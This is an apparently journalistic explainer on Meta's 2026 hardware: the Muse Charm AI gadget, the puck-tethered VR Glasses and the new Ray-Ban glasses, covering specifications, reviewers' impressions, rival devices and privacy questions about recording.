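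US orders opened on 1 December, and the Charm was due in Meta's own shops on 3 December, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Muse Charm is a $299 pocket AI gadget* (2026). The requirement to order through Muse advertises the agent's ability to shop. It probably loses Meta few customers, because buyers need the Muse app to set up the device anyway. It also means that everyone who orders this way already has the free version.

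Meta sells the Charm only to adults in the United States. Gizchina's *Meta Muse Charm Is Here* (2026) reports that there is no date for a European launch.

The Charm is the first product from Meta's Future Design Studio, which Billy Sorrentino leads and wants to keep below 20 designers. Meta hired him from Apple a year ago along with Alan Dye, now its chief design officer. In Cool Hunting's *Slow Is Smooth* (2026), the two men say the Charm grew out of a 3D-printed experiment. The studio's first recruits started in February 2026, so the device took at most ten months to reach the shops. Sorrentino says part of his job has been persuading Meta, which is used to releasing things early and fixing them in public, that polish is worth the trouble.

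### How it works

The owner presses a button on the side, which reads their fingerprint, and starts talking. The 2-inch OLED touchscreen mostly shows the Muse character, whose name, look and voice the owner chooses. People can tap the screen, but they control the device mainly by voice, according to MacRumors' *Meta Launches $299 Muse Charm* (2026).

The Charm has a 5-megapixel camera on the front and a 9-megapixel one on the back. If Anna, the diner from the earlier example, runs out of coffee, she can point the Charm at the empty jar and ask Muse to add coffee to her shopping list. Muse can also work on longer jobs in the background and show the result on the screen. Meta's examples are a cheaper flight to Rome and a reminder to leave for a birthday party with the cake.

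Meta promises up to 24 hours of battery life, so most owners will probably charge the Charm every night. It has an IP54 rating, so it should survive dust, light rain and spills but not submersion.

Anna needs an iPhone or an Android phone with the Muse app to set up the Charm. After that, it connects by itself over Wi-Fi or Verizon's 5G, so her phone can be switched off or in another city. The Charm also has Bluetooth. The agent runs on Meta's servers, so the Charm presumably can't do much where there is no signal.

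The price includes 12 months of Verizon service. Owners then need a paid plan to keep the mobile connection, and Meta hasn't announced what it will cost. At $10 a month, for example, a Charm would cost $419 over two years. An owner who didn't pay could presumably still use it over Wi-Fi, but would lose the mobile connection, which is the best reason to own one.

### What testers found

Mark Gurman reviewed the Charm for Bloomberg on 1 December and found that it did little that the free app doesn't do. He ordered food and booked a haircut with it, whereas the PYMNTS tester failed to order a pizza through Muse. But he found that the Charm can't make ordinary phone calls or use iMessage, Apple's messaging service, and that its audio stuttered on weak connections.

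The stuttering is a bigger problem on the Muse Charm than it would be on a phone. Someone with a bad signal can type a message to Muse on a phone and wait for the answer, but the Charm's 2-inch screen leaves very little room for typing.

The Muse Charm can't make calls, which is awkward for Meta because it tells buyers to "leave your phone behind". A buyer who did that on the way to dinner could ask Muse to move the booking to eight o'clock, but couldn't call the friend already waiting outside the restaurant.

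| What someone might want to do | With the Muse Charm | With the Muse app on a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Start talking to Muse | Press one button | Open the app |
| Show Muse an object | Yes | Yes |
| Check the details of a purchase before approving it | On a 2-inch screen | On a full-size screen |
| Make an ordinary phone call | No | Yes |
| Use iMessage | No | Yes, on an iPhone |
| Reach Muse with the phone at home | Yes | No |
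| Pay for the mobile connection | Free for a year, then a separate plan | The plan the owner already has |

Purchases with many details are harder to check on a screen the size of a watch face than on a phone. This hardly matters for a pizza, but a flight to Rome has dates, times, an airport and a baggage allowance to check.

Josh Rubin of Cool Hunting has carried a Charm since he interviewed the designers on 30 November, to see "whether it can be useful without being handed our data". That is a hard test, because the agent can't sort out a calendar without access to it.

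In *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, written for Android Authority, Radochia (2026) used the Muse app on a phone and found it "actually pretty good". He had been slow to warm to AI, and he liked that the app didn't open with an intimidating blank page or make him feel that he needed a tutorial. He recommends it as a first stop for people who are new to AI. His experience makes the Charm harder to sell, since he got all of this without buying anything.

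Other writers have judged the idea without reporting tests of their own. Gizchina's reviewer thinks most of the features could run on a smartphone and calls the 5G connection the Charm's strongest advantage. Siegler (2026) is harsher, writing in *Third Time's a Muse Charm* that a Mac, an iPhone or an Apple Watch does everything the Charm can do, and does it better. Gurman used the device and found nothing surprising that would make their opinions count for less.

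Meta weakened the case for buying a Charm instead of an Apple Watch when it brought Muse to the watch on 9 November, three weeks before the Charm went on sale. MacRumors' *Meta's Muse AI Agent Comes to Apple Watch* (2026) reports that people can text the agent from their wrist, dictate to it or call it, and put a shortcut to it on the watch face. Apple also sells watches with their own mobile connection, which can make ordinary calls. Someone who owns one already has most of what the Charm offers, apart from the cameras.

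### Why Meta wants a separate device

Meta's stated reason for the Charm is that it makes Muse available "even when you're away from your phone or computer", or not wearing AI glasses. Hutchinson (2026), in *Muse Charm launches in the US*, thinks the idea is that people will hand over tasks as they think of them. This has some merit, since a person who remembers a task while walking the dog may forget it again by the time they have unlocked a phone, dealt with new messages and found the app.

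But a phone can get close to the same convenience. Owners of recent iPhones can set the Action Button on the side to open any app, including Muse. Sorrentino explained the thinking behind that button to Cool Hunting in 2024, when he still worked for Apple. The Charm therefore saves only a few seconds, and most people who are away from their phones have chosen to be. Some of them might like a device that can add milk to a shopping list but can't show them Instagram. They are the most natural customers for the Charm, although the problem Gurman raised with calls will put some of them off too.

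Siegler offers a better explanation. In his account, Meta has repeatedly tried to loosen the iPhone's hold on people's lives and failed. The HTC First, a phone built around Facebook, failed in 2013. A year later the company bought the VR firm Oculus for $2 billion, and Siegler estimates that it has spent more than $100 billion on VR since then. Portal, its video-calling device for the home, faded away after the pandemic. Even the Ray-Ban glasses, which did sell, need a phone.

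This dependence has cost Meta advertising revenue. In 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask people's permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites, and many people said no. Meta wants its agent to handle people's shopping, email and appointments, so it has good reason to worry about a rival controlling the phone the agent runs on.

Siegler writes that the Charm is the first Meta device since the HTC First that works without being tied to a phone, so he sees it as a sign of where the company is going. He expects a watch and eventually a "Muse Phone". Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, would neither confirm nor deny a phone on a podcast with Gurman in early December. Siegler thinks it doesn't really matter whether the Charm sells well, since it is one of many devices Meta plans to build around Muse.

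He may well be right about Meta's motives, but that isn't much of a reason to buy a Charm. If the device is mainly practice for a later product, its buyers are paying $299 to help Meta develop that product.

### The Humane AI Pin and today's rivals

People who doubt the Charm can point to the Humane AI Pin as a precedent. Humane, a startup founded by former Apple employees, began selling the Pin in 2024 for $699 plus $24 a month. The wearer clipped it to their clothes and talked to it, and it could project text onto their palm with a laser. Like the Charm, it had a camera and its own mobile connection. Reviewers found it slow and often wrong. In February 2025 HP bought most of Humane's assets, and the Pins lost their online features at the end of the month. Below his entry on the Charm, Tsai links to his 2025 post on the end of the Pin.

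Meta has avoided several of Humane's mistakes with the Charm. It costs less than half as much as Humane's AI Pin did and needs no subscription in the first year. AI is also far better than it was in 2024, and millions of people were using Muse before Meta asked them to buy hardware for it. If the Charm flops, its owners will still have the same agent on their phones, with everything it has learned about them, a fallback Humane's customers didn't have.

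The Charm still has to compete with the phone. Humane's failure didn't quite settle whether people want a separate device for AI, because its defenders could blame slow software and a high price. The Charm is a fairer test of that question. If people like Muse but don't use the Charm, the most likely explanation will be that their phones already do what they need.

The Charm depends on its maker's servers, as the Pin did. Meta is in no danger of running out of money, but it has given up on devices before, including Portal.

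*AI Wearables to Know* (Mitchell, 2026) describes three smaller versions of the idea from other companies. Bee, which Amazon agreed to buy in 2025, captures its wearer's conversations and turns them into summaries and reminders. Friend is a pendant that listens to its surroundings and sends messages to the wearer's phone, more for company than for getting things done. Plaud makes AI voice recorders. All of these mainly listen and write, while the Charm gives access to an agent that can also book and buy things. Apple had been working on its own AI pendant but has reportedly shelved it, according to MacRumors. Apple may see no market for one, or may just be happy for people to keep using iPhones.

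### Who the Charm records

Dye and Sorrentino told Cool Hunting that they designed the Charm to earn the trust of people who are wary of Meta. The friendly character probably helps. Radochia says Muse put him at ease straight away. But the character gives people no information about where recordings go.

In ordinary use, the Charm looks less intrusive than some of its rivals. Gizchina reports that, according to Meta, the cameras take pictures only when the owner asks or taps the screen. The owner starts a conversation by pressing the button, whereas Bee and Friend are built to listen to what happens around them. The fingerprint sensor also offers some protection if the Charm is lost, which is quite likely with something this small. TechSpot notes that Meta sells cases and straps to attach it to a bag or keys.

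Meeting notes are the exception, because they require the microphones to stay on while other people talk. Suppose Anna puts her Charm on the table at work and asks it to take notes, and a colleague mentions that he is about to have an operation. He may not know what the puck is. Meta advertises the feature to the owner as "Meeting notes, taken for you" and doesn't appear to have said what, if anything, tells the other people in the room that the microphones are on, so they seem to depend on Anna to mention it.

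Meta also hasn't said how long it keeps the audio, TechSpot reports. If Meta counts meeting notes among the interactions it uses for AI training, the colleague's remark could become training material, and only Anna could have opted out. Notes can also reach people they weren't meant for. Meta suspended sharing in Muse after sensitive documents turned up in shared chats, according to another TechSpot headline.

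Anna could get into trouble as well. In California, for example, recording a confidential conversation generally requires the consent of everyone in it. She could break the same law with a phone or a Plaud recorder, but the Charm makes it easier to forget to ask for consent because she can start the notes with one press and a short request. Meta could deal with much of this by having the Charm announce aloud that it is taking notes and by publishing a date for deleting the audio.

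Hutchinson cites a Guardian report from 2 December that the UK parliament will ban smart glasses "and other wearable devices capable of recording" from the following week. Meta doesn't sell the Charm in Britain yet, but an American visitor could bring one. It's unclear whether a Charm on a keyring would count as wearable, though one on a strap around the neck probably would.

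## Whether 100-gram glasses can replace the VR headset

The Meta VR Glasses could replace a headset for someone who mainly wants to watch films or work on a large private screen. They are much less suited to active VR games, because their picture is narrower than a Quest's and they don't come with controllers. Meta promises that people can wear the glasses for hours, but testers have described trying them for 20 or 45 minutes, so comfort over a whole evening is unproven.

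### Moving the computer into a pocket

A headset such as the Quest 3 is a complete computer worn on the face. Besides screens and lenses, it holds a processor, a battery and a cooling system, and it needs a strap strong enough to hold it all in place. *Meta's new $1,300 VR Glasses* (Horaczek, 2026) explains how Meta split this hardware in two. The frame of the new glasses keeps the displays, lenses, cameras and speakers. A compute puck that clips to a pocket or bag strap holds the rest, including a Qualcomm Snapdragon Reality Elite processor.

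*Meta VR Glasses Officially Announced, Shipping Spring 2027 For $1300* (Heaney, 2026) reports that the frame does no computing. When the wearer turns, the cameras send images down the cable to the puck, which works out how the head has moved, draws the new view and sends it back to the displays. This has to happen many times a second, or the scene would lag behind the wearer's movements. The cable, which also powers the frame, therefore contains optical fibre to carry large amounts of data as light. Without a processor, the frame needs no fan, and its magnesium alloy spreads the remaining heat.

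The displays are micro-OLED panels, tiny screens that need no backlight because their pixels produce their own light. The pancake lenses in front of them bounce the light back and forth before it reaches the eye, which lets the screen sit much closer to the lens than an ordinary lens would allow. The Quest 3 has pancake lenses too, so the puck probably accounts for most of the difference in weight.

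Meta had already used a puck with Orion, a 98-gram prototype pair of augmented reality glasses that overlay images on the real world. According to Road to VR's *Meta Orion Interview Dives Deep Into Details*, Meta believes a device has to stay under 100 grams to feel like glasses rather than goggles, which probably explains the target for the VR Glasses. But Orion's puck was wireless, according to Road to VR's *Meta Reveals ‘Orion’ Prototype AR Glasses with Impressive Field-of-view*. To remove the cable from the VR Glasses, Meta would have to put a battery back in the frame.

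Before the launch, the press called the device Project Phoenix, Puffin or Loma. A summary of the leaks by space4games, *XR's Next Big Thing?*, correctly predicted that Meta would aim it less at gamers than at people who want to watch immersive video or work.

### The weight on the head and in total

| | Quest 3 | Meta VR Glasses |
|---|---|---|
| On the head | 515 g | About 100 g |
| In the pocket | Nothing | About 300 g |
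| Total | 515 g | About 400 g |

The glasses put about 81% less weight on the wearer's head than a Quest 3, a reduction of some 415 grams. But about 300 of those grams moved to the wearer's pocket, so the whole system is only about 115 grams, or 22%, lighter.

The puck's weight comes from *Meta VR Glasses Announced* (Duro, 2026), a post on a small VR blog, so the total weight is less certain than the weight on the head. The total also leaves out the cable. If the puck turned out to weigh 400 grams, the two systems would weigh about the same. That would hardly affect comfort, because most people can carry a heavy phone in a pocket all day without minding, but few want to wear half a kilo on their face.

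The VR Glasses have ordinary folding arms and adjustable nose pads, so the nose and ears carry all 100 grams, whereas a Quest's strap spreads its weight around the head. They weigh about twice as much as Meta's camera glasses and three times as much as a pair of Ray-Ban Aviators. Android Central's *Meta made a VR headset that's 83% lighter and 60% smaller* says they come in two sizes and aren't meant for all-day wear. Many people would be comfortable watching a short clip, but a long film could leave them with a sore nose.

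### Why the picture is sharp but narrow

Pixels per degree measures how many pixels fill one degree of the wearer's view, so a higher number means a sharper picture. It is tied to two other figures by a simple rule:

pixels across the panel ≈ pixels per degree × width of the view in degrees

Each panel in the VR Glasses is 2,412 pixels wide, and Meta states a sharpness of 37 pixels per degree. Dividing the width by the sharpness gives a view about 65 degrees wide, but Meta advertises 70.

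The small gap probably arises because lenses usually spread the pixels more thinly towards the edges, and Duro describes 37 as the figure for the centre of the picture. The average is about 34.5 pixels per degree across the 70-degree width of the view, and 34.7 over its height (2,288 pixels over 66 degrees). Meta's published numbers are therefore consistent with each other.

Meta got most of the extra sharpness by accepting a smaller view and packing the pixels into it, which Android Central calls "the trick". The new panel has only 17% more pixels across than the Quest 3's, which is 2,064 pixels wide. By the same rule, if Meta had stretched the new panel over the Quest 3's 110 degrees, it would have averaged about 22 pixels per degree, against about 19 for the Quest 3. Both averages are rough, partly because an advertised width may count what the two eyes see together.

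A person standing a metre from a wall would see about 1.4 metres of its width with the VR Glasses' 70-degree view and almost 2.9 metres with the Quest 3's 110-degree view. The VR Glasses' view is also less tall, so it covers less than half the Quest 3's area in square degrees.

Published figures for field of view and sharpness don't always agree because sites measure them differently. The VR Glasses' horizontal field of view is 40 degrees narrower than the Quest 3's, which is 110 degrees. Android Central puts the difference at 25 degrees, but its figure of 85 degrees for the glasses is close to the 87 degrees that Heaney reports for their diagonal field of view.

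Meta's name for the screen, the "5K Infinite Display", is also easy to misread. *Meta's new featherweight VR Glasses take a swing at Apple Vision Pro* (Mehta, 2026) reports 5K for each eye, but Heaney's panel figures work out to about 2.4K for each eye, or nearly 5K for both together. Both eyes see mostly the same picture, so the wearer doesn't see a film in 5K.

A 65-inch television watched from two metres away fills about 40 degrees of a person's view. In the VR Glasses, a virtual screen of that size would be about 1,500 pixels wide, fewer than the 1,920 of a full HD television. At 52 degrees, the screen could show every pixel of a full HD film and would still fit comfortably in view. The panel can't show every pixel of a 4K film, which is 3,840 pixels wide. People who own a good 4K television would therefore get a bigger picture from the VR Glasses, but not a more detailed one.

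### Control by looking and pinching

The VR Glasses use four cameras to follow the wearer's eyes. Pero (2026), in *Meta VR Glasses Hands-On*, describes a short calibration in which he looked at a series of dots and pinched each one to train the system on his eye movements. He could then select things by looking at them and pinching. To scroll, he made a fist and slid his thumb over the top. Meta took this gesture from the Meta Ray-Ban Display, but the VR Glasses detect it without the wristband that Display owners wear.

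Eye tracking also saves processing power. People see fine detail only in the small area they are looking at directly, so the puck draws that area in full detail and the rest more roughly. This technique, called foveated rendering, and the faster processor are the two reasons Quest games run at a noticeably higher resolution on the VR Glasses. The cameras must track the eye continuously, or the wearer would see the rough parts.

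In *Meta VR Glasses hands-on*, Bell (2026) sided firmly with Meta, and the headline calls hand and eye tracking "so much better than a controller". That seems right for menus, where looking at an app is quicker than aiming a controller at it. Games are harder to control this way because a pinch lacks the physical feedback of a trigger, which a player can press without looking, and the cameras have to be able to see the hand. To address this, Meta offers games designed for bare hands and lets people connect controllers for the rest.

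### Hologram calls

Video calls are awkward in VR because the device covers the caller's eyes and no camera has a clear view of their face. Meta's solution, Hologram, comes from a long research project called Codec Avatars. A codec compresses something and then rebuilds it. Here, sensors track the caller's face, and software reduces each expression to a small amount of data, which it uses to rebuild a photorealistic moving face.

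If someone wearing the VR Glasses made a WhatsApp call, a person answering on an ordinary phone would see a lifelike face that moves as the caller's does. Heaney compares this with Personas on the Apple Vision Pro. If the person answering also wore VR Glasses, the caller would appear in front of them as a life-size hologram. Quest 3 owners will eventually be able to see these holograms too.

Heaney explains that at launch Meta will send a slightly different picture to each eye, which gives an impression of depth, but only from the front. Anna's mother couldn't walk round Anna's figure and see the back of her head. Meta plans to make the figures fully three-dimensional later and to use them across its VR system in place of its current cartoon avatars.

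Hologram could be a good reason for families who live far apart to buy two pairs, but two pairs cost $2,600. For most early buyers, the other person will be on a phone and will see a computer's reconstruction of the wearer on a flat screen, while a normal video call would show the wearer's actual face.

### What Meta wants people to use them for

Meta's slogan is "A Cinema, Courtside Seat, and Workspace in Just 100 Grams". The main promises are:

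- **Films.** The glasses support Dolby Vision, a format for brighter and more varied colour, and have the film company IMAX's certification for home devices. Wearers can download films before a journey. Wheatley (2026), in *Meta tries to resurrect the metaverse with its new VR Glasses*, reports that Disney+ planned to offer 3D films for the device from November, with effects that spread into the room around the wearer.
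- **Sport.** Meta promises more than 100 live events.
- **Work.** The wearer can place several virtual monitors side by side and type on a keyboard that the glasses project onto a table.
- **Games.** More than 75 games at launch will work with hand gestures alone. They include versions of *Ace Attorney* and *Two Point Hospital*. Xbox Cloud Gaming adds hundreds of ordinary games that run on Microsoft's servers, and people with controllers can play everything made for Quest.

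Meta's best example may be a long flight, which Takahashi also describes. The passenger sits still, so the cable hardly gets in the way, and the neighbours can't see the screen. The sides of the frame are open, so the passenger can still notice somebody offering a drink. The glasses also take up far less room in a bag than a Quest.

The narrow view is also less noticeable in films and office work. People watching a film look straight ahead at a picture that has edges anyway. In a game, an enemy can come from the side, and a player with a 70-degree view has to turn their head to see it.

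The open sides help most when the glasses show the real room through their cameras, because the camera picture joins up with what the wearer can see around it. Heaney finds this ironic in a product with "VR" in its name. For full VR, the wearer snaps on light blockers that cover the gaps, which hides the real room but makes the edges of the picture much more obvious.

### What testers found

Journalists who tried the glasses were mostly impressed, but Meta ran the demonstrations and chose the apps and setting, and it had every reason to pick ones that worked well. Access was also limited. The VR blogger Skarredghost flew from Italy to Connect hoping to try the glasses and queued for what he thought was a demonstration. In Skarredghost (2026), *My exciting and embarrassing interview with Boz*, he describes finding only a marketing video and a pair of the glasses in a display box.

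Pero tried the glasses for about 20 minutes for Gizmodo. He watched a Billie Eilish concert and a clip of the New York Knicks, and saw none of the obvious fuzziness he associated with the Quest 3. He played *Beat Saber*, in which players slice blocks in time to music, and found it quick and immersive. The racing game *Forza* ran surprisingly smoothly over the internet. He also used three virtual monitors, but couldn't see himself choosing to work that way except perhaps on a plane.

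His main complaint was that the virtual keyboard lagged slightly, which he thought might be a fault in the demonstration. The puck hardly bothered him. He didn't feel the tiredness in his face and head that he would expect from a headset, though the session was short. The room was also fairly dim, so he wanted to see how well the glasses would work in full sun.

For Android Central, Nicholas Sutrich tried *Beat Saber Flux*, a new version that he said was heavily changed to suit hand tracking. He thought the glasses' panels were very bright and crisp. The view felt narrower to him than a Quest's, but wider than that of even the best smart glasses.

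In Tom's Guide's *I just wore Meta's new VR glasses*, Scott Younker describes headsets as bulky and isolating and admits he was sceptical before trying the VR Glasses. Afterwards, he called them the future of VR. His change of mind is better evidence of whether Meta can reach new buyers than praise from people who already love VR, because they might overlook a heavy headset.

Lance Ulanoff had a longer, 45-minute session in early November. In TechRadar's *Meta's VR glasses gave me something Vision Pro and Galaxy XR haven't*, he praises the films and the virtual desktops, and says he didn't want to take the glasses off. Samsung's Galaxy XR headset weighs 545 grams.

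These reports are good evidence that the picture is sharp, the controls work and the glasses feel light at first, because four people would notice if any of this were badly wrong. But none of the reports describes watching a whole film, taking the glasses on a bus or using them every day for a week. Many buyers put headsets away after the novelty fades, and a demonstration can't show whether they would do the same with the VR Glasses.

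### The sceptics' objections

Skarredghost did not get to wear the glasses, but he had tried a similar design in China and spoke to many people who had worn Meta's. In *My take on Meta VR Glasses* (Skarredghost, 2026), he divides the loudest critics into Vision Pro fans and committed VR enthusiasts. The enthusiasts dislike Meta, compare the narrow view to looking through binoculars, and doubt that such small glasses will stay in place during energetic games. Meta plans a fitness strap, but Skarredghost expects a Quest to be more stable.

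The narrow field of view is the most serious of these objections, because Meta can't fix it with a software update. Quest 3 owners can judge the loss for themselves with a simulator on Duro's blog, which cuts the headset's picture down to 70 degrees.

Skarredghost replies that the harshest critics of a device are usually people it wasn't made for. Every maker has to compromise, and Meta gave up width for lightness. This answers enthusiasts who want the most immersive headset possible, but it is less comforting for Quest owners who have waited for a successor, since they were Meta's customers until now.

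The cable also matters most to players, who have to keep it out of the way as they duck and swing their arms, while a person watching a film can forget about it. The Quest's main advantage when it came out in 2019 was that it needed no separate computer. Meta has now gone back to a wire, although the computer it connects to is small enough to carry around.

The price makes the missing controllers harder to justify. The VR Glasses cost $1,299.99 with 128 GB of storage, while a Quest 3 costs $600 with 512 GB and a pair of controllers. Buyers can add a memory card to the puck and connect the controllers from a Quest 3 or 3S if they own one. Some shops will sell a bundle. But a newcomer who wants to play most of the Quest library must spend more than the advertised price, which is already about $300 above the upper limit the *Wall Street Journal* reported.

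Nobody can order the glasses yet. Ulanoff takes "spring" to mean between April and early June, so the wait from the keynote will be at least six months. In that time Meta could fix the keyboard and its rivals could catch up.

### The rivals

| Device | Price | View (width × height) | Pixels per degree at the centre | Mainly for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta VR Glasses | $1,299.99 | 70° × 66° | 37 | Films, sport and work |
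| Quest 3 | $600 | 110° × 96° | 25 | Games |
| Steam Frame | $1,059 | 110° × 110° | About 25 | Games |
| Apple Vision Pro | $3,700 | 100° × 73° | 44 | Films and work |
| Xreal Aura | Not known at the time of Connect | 70° diagonally | Not given | Films and work |

Valve's Steam Frame costs $240 less than the VR Glasses and is the better choice for most people who play games. It has a much wider view and twice the storage, and it comes with controllers. It is worse at mixing virtual objects with the real room, because its outward cameras show only a rough black-and-white picture, and it can't track bare hands. The VR Glasses should suit most people who mainly want to watch video.

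Apple's Vision Pro is the closest match to the VR Glasses in purpose. It weighs about 600 grams, six times as much, and Zuckerberg joked about its weight on stage. It also has a cable, which runs to a battery in the pocket. Its picture is wider and probably sharper in the centre, although Android Central gives it only 34 pixels per degree, while Duro gives it 44.

The panel width helps reconcile those figures. Duro lists the Vision Pro at 3,660 pixels across 100 degrees, an average of about 37 pixels per degree, only slightly more than the VR Glasses' 34.5. This fits Pero's impression that the two screens are of similar quality, though he hadn't used the Vision Pro extensively. The VR Glasses reach a similar density with less than half as many pixels because their field of view is smaller.

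Vision Pro owners complain that it is unfair to compare a new device with one that came out nearly three years earlier. Skarredghost half agrees. He says the two products serve the same purposes but differ in specifications, timing and intended buyers. Still, the Vision Pro's age is no reason for someone with $1,300 to spend in 2027 to ignore the differences between them. Apple may also have a lighter Vision Pro by then. Hall (2026), in *Apple isn't giving up on Vision Pro yet*, reports that one could be in the works.

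Aura, from the Chinese company Xreal, looks most like Meta's device. It is a pair of glasses wired to a puck with the same Qualcomm processor, and it runs Google's Android XR system. The main difference is that Aura's wearers see the room through the lenses, with images laid over it, while Meta's wearers see a camera picture of the room on an opaque screen. Heaney thinks the two products offer basically the same thing, but that Meta's has a wider view (87 degrees diagonally against 70) and a higher resolution, and adds eye tracking and optional controllers.

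Aura is less suited to full VR because it lacks an opaque screen, which can darken a virtual cinema and replace the room completely. But people who only want to watch a film on a flight may not care. Xreal planned to ship Aura in the autumn of 2026, months ahead of Meta, and hadn't announced a price when Meta showed its own glasses. If Aura is much cheaper, the wider view in Meta's glasses may not be enough to make people wait for them.

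### What happens to Quest

The press has described the glasses as a replacement for VR headsets, but Meta has avoided the word. Android Central declared the era of "giant, heavy VR headsets" over, and the headline on Younker's article called clunky headsets "officially dead". GamesRadar+'s *The Meta Quest 4 isn't a Meta Quest at all* treated the glasses as the next Quest under another name.

Ryan Cairns, Meta's vice president of VR, rejected that idea, calling the glasses "a different product for a different market" (Hayden, 2026, *What Meta VR Glasses Mean for the Future of Quest*). Cairns places them at the top of a range of glasses that starts with audio-only models. Hayden agrees that they are not a straightforward replacement, since they cost much more, show less and aren't mainly for games, but he still thinks Meta has relegated Quest.

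Meta's statements about Quest have become steadily less encouraging:

- In December 2025, an internal memo leaked. It described a gaming headset that would be a big upgrade on the Quest 3, at a noticeably higher price because Meta would no longer subsidise it. There were also reports of an ultralight device with a puck for the first half of 2027, which became the VR Glasses.
- In July 2026, Andrew Bosworth denied that Meta had given up on VR and said it was working on several next-generation headsets, as IT之家's *Meta CTO博斯沃思：Meta正开发多款下一代VR头显* (2026) relates. He told people to watch Connect for more.
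- At Connect, Meta showed the glasses but no Quest.
- On 21 October, Zuckerberg repeated to investors that Meta would release new VR devices only when it had "major breakthroughs". He also said it would invest in VR more slowly so that it could put personal superintelligence first, according to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026).
- On 3 November, Hall (2026), in *Your Meta Quest headset might soon be retired*, reported that Meta was ending support for two popular Quest models.

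None of this means Meta has cancelled Quest. Meta still updates the software of the Quest 3 and 3S, and companies routinely stop supporting old models. The gaming headset from the memo may still arrive, but Meta has given no date for it, and a big upgrade to the Quest 3 might not count as a "major breakthrough". People who want a better gaming headset soon have little reason to wait for Meta.

The missing Quest name is weaker evidence, because Meta dropped the well-known Oculus name in 2021 and went on making the same kind of headset. The VR Glasses also run the same operating system as the Quest 3 and play the same games.

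This shared software also means that neglecting Quest could hurt the glasses. Output Lag notes that Quest has the most users in VR and that the glasses need a library of VR software to attract buyers. Developers make VR games mostly for people with $600 headsets. If Quest owners stop buying new games or move to the Steam Frame, developers will have less reason to make them, and the few people with $1,300 glasses won't make up the difference. Films and sport depend much less on Quest, because Disney and the sports leagues can supply them even if people stop buying headsets.

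## What the new Ray-Ban glasses change, with and without a camera

Meta's new Ray-Bans, unlike the VR Glasses, are already on sale, and buyers can now choose between the Ray-Ban Meta Gen 3, which has a camera, and the Ray-Ban Meta Audio, which doesn't. The Gen 3 is only slightly better than the pair it replaces. Leaving out the camera removes most of the privacy objection to the Audio, but it does much less to address the objection to Meta's glasses in general, because Meta still sells camera models and the cheapest costs $100 less than the Audio.

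| | Ray-Ban Meta Gen 2 | Ray-Ban Meta Gen 3 | Ray-Ban Meta Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting price at launch | $379 | $449 | $349 |
| Camera | 12 megapixels, 3K video | 12 megapixels, 3K video | None |
| Longest battery life Meta promises | 8 hours | 9 hours | 12 hours |
| Can answer questions about what the wearer sees | Yes | Yes | No |

### What Gen 3 adds for $70

According to the VR.org guide, the Gen 3 has six microphones, an action button and an hour more battery life than the Gen 2. Pero (2026), in *Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 3) Review*, found that much more had stayed the same than had changed. He counted the controls as unchanged, so the new button can't have made much difference to him.

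The battery does seem better. Pero played music for an hour at about 60% volume, and the charge fell from 100% to 85%. At that rate a full battery would last a little over six and a half hours, compared with about five for the Gen 2. This is only a rough estimate, because batteries don't always drain evenly, but it fits Meta's claim of a small gain.

Meta says the extra microphone helps cut background noise on calls by up to 90%, but it disappointed in Pero's tests. He made calls outdoors, then indoors with noise playing from his laptop, and the two people he called could clearly hear cars, trains and other voices. With earlier Ray-Ban Metas, he had talked in the middle of Manhattan without the other person realising he was outside. He still thinks the Gen 3 is better for calls than most earbuds.

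Android Authority reported that the glasses Meta sells under its own name already had six microphones and a 12-megapixel camera. One of those models, the Meta Fury, also had the smaller camera that Meta has now put in the Gen 3. The Gen 3 therefore mostly brings Ray-Bans up to the level of Meta's cheaper glasses, and anyone who doesn't care about the Ray-Ban name can now buy an Adventurer for $249. In *Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 3) review*, published in November, Bell (2026) called the Gen 3 Meta's best AI glasses but "only slightly better than other recent models", and the headline said the upgrades cost too much.

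The new frames may be a better reason to buy a pair. They are the Zena, which has a cat's-eye shape, and the Aviator, one of Ray-Ban's best-known designs. An ordinary Aviator has a thin wire frame with very little room for a battery, speakers and a camera, which may be why Meta didn't offer one until the third generation. The Gen 3's arms are a millimetre slimmer than before, and their tips adjust to fit wider heads.

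The camera is 36% smaller, which Pero felt was both an upgrade and a downgrade. The smaller camera makes the glasses look better on the wearer but is harder for other people to spot.

Pero's favourite audio feature, spatial audio, came through a software update in September. It makes music seem to surround the listener, and he found ordinary sound a bit tinny afterwards. Wearers can also play the same sound on both sides or turn one side up, which should help people who hear better with one ear. Meta plans to add surround-sound recording in Dolby Atmos by the end of the year.

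### The Display model becomes easier to buy

The Meta Ray-Ban Display, the model with a screen, has the same hardware and US price as before. The research firm Techsponential says in its report *Meta Connect 2026* that the Display had been sold out almost since launch, but that Meta now has more and will sell them online.

Meta planned to give some American owners early access to the Display's new hologram calls in the autumn, but new software doesn't help people who can't get the lenses they need. Techsponential's analyst has kept his pair in a drawer most of the time because he needs progressive lenses, which combine several strengths in one lens, and the Display supports only a single prescription within a fairly narrow range.

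### Glasses that work as a hearing aid

Hearing enhancement is software that turns some of Meta's glasses into what Zuckerberg called an "FDA-cleared, over-the-counter hearing aid". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Since 2022 it has let companies sell certain hearing aids directly to adults without a hearing test, a prescription or a fitting by a specialist.

"Cleared" means less than many buyers will assume. A company gets clearance by showing the FDA that its device is about as safe and effective as a similar one already legally on sale. The FDA doesn't normally test the device itself, and it doesn't judge whether the device is better than its competitors. "Approval" is a stricter process that the FDA mainly uses for high-risk devices such as pacemakers.

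The feature is for adults with "perceived mild to moderate hearing loss", in Zuckerberg's words, quoted by Huamani and Ortutay. "Perceived" means that buyers judge their own hearing. The typical customer finds it hard to follow a conversation in a restaurant. Someone who can't follow one in a quiet room probably needs a stronger hearing aid, and anyone who suddenly loses their hearing should see a doctor.

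Meta's glasses already had Conversation Focus, which makes it easier to hear the person the wearer is talking to in a noisy place. A hearing aid has to do more, because it must make up for the sounds its wearer hears badly in any setting. HearingTracker, a hearing aid review site, tested Ray-Ban Meta glasses with Conversation Focus. For more help with hearing, it recommended Nuance Audio glasses, which are made by Meta's partner EssilorLuxottica and lack the wireless features. For still more help, it recommended other hearing aids. The test predates hearing enhancement, so it can't show how well the new feature works, but Meta does have to catch up with these products.

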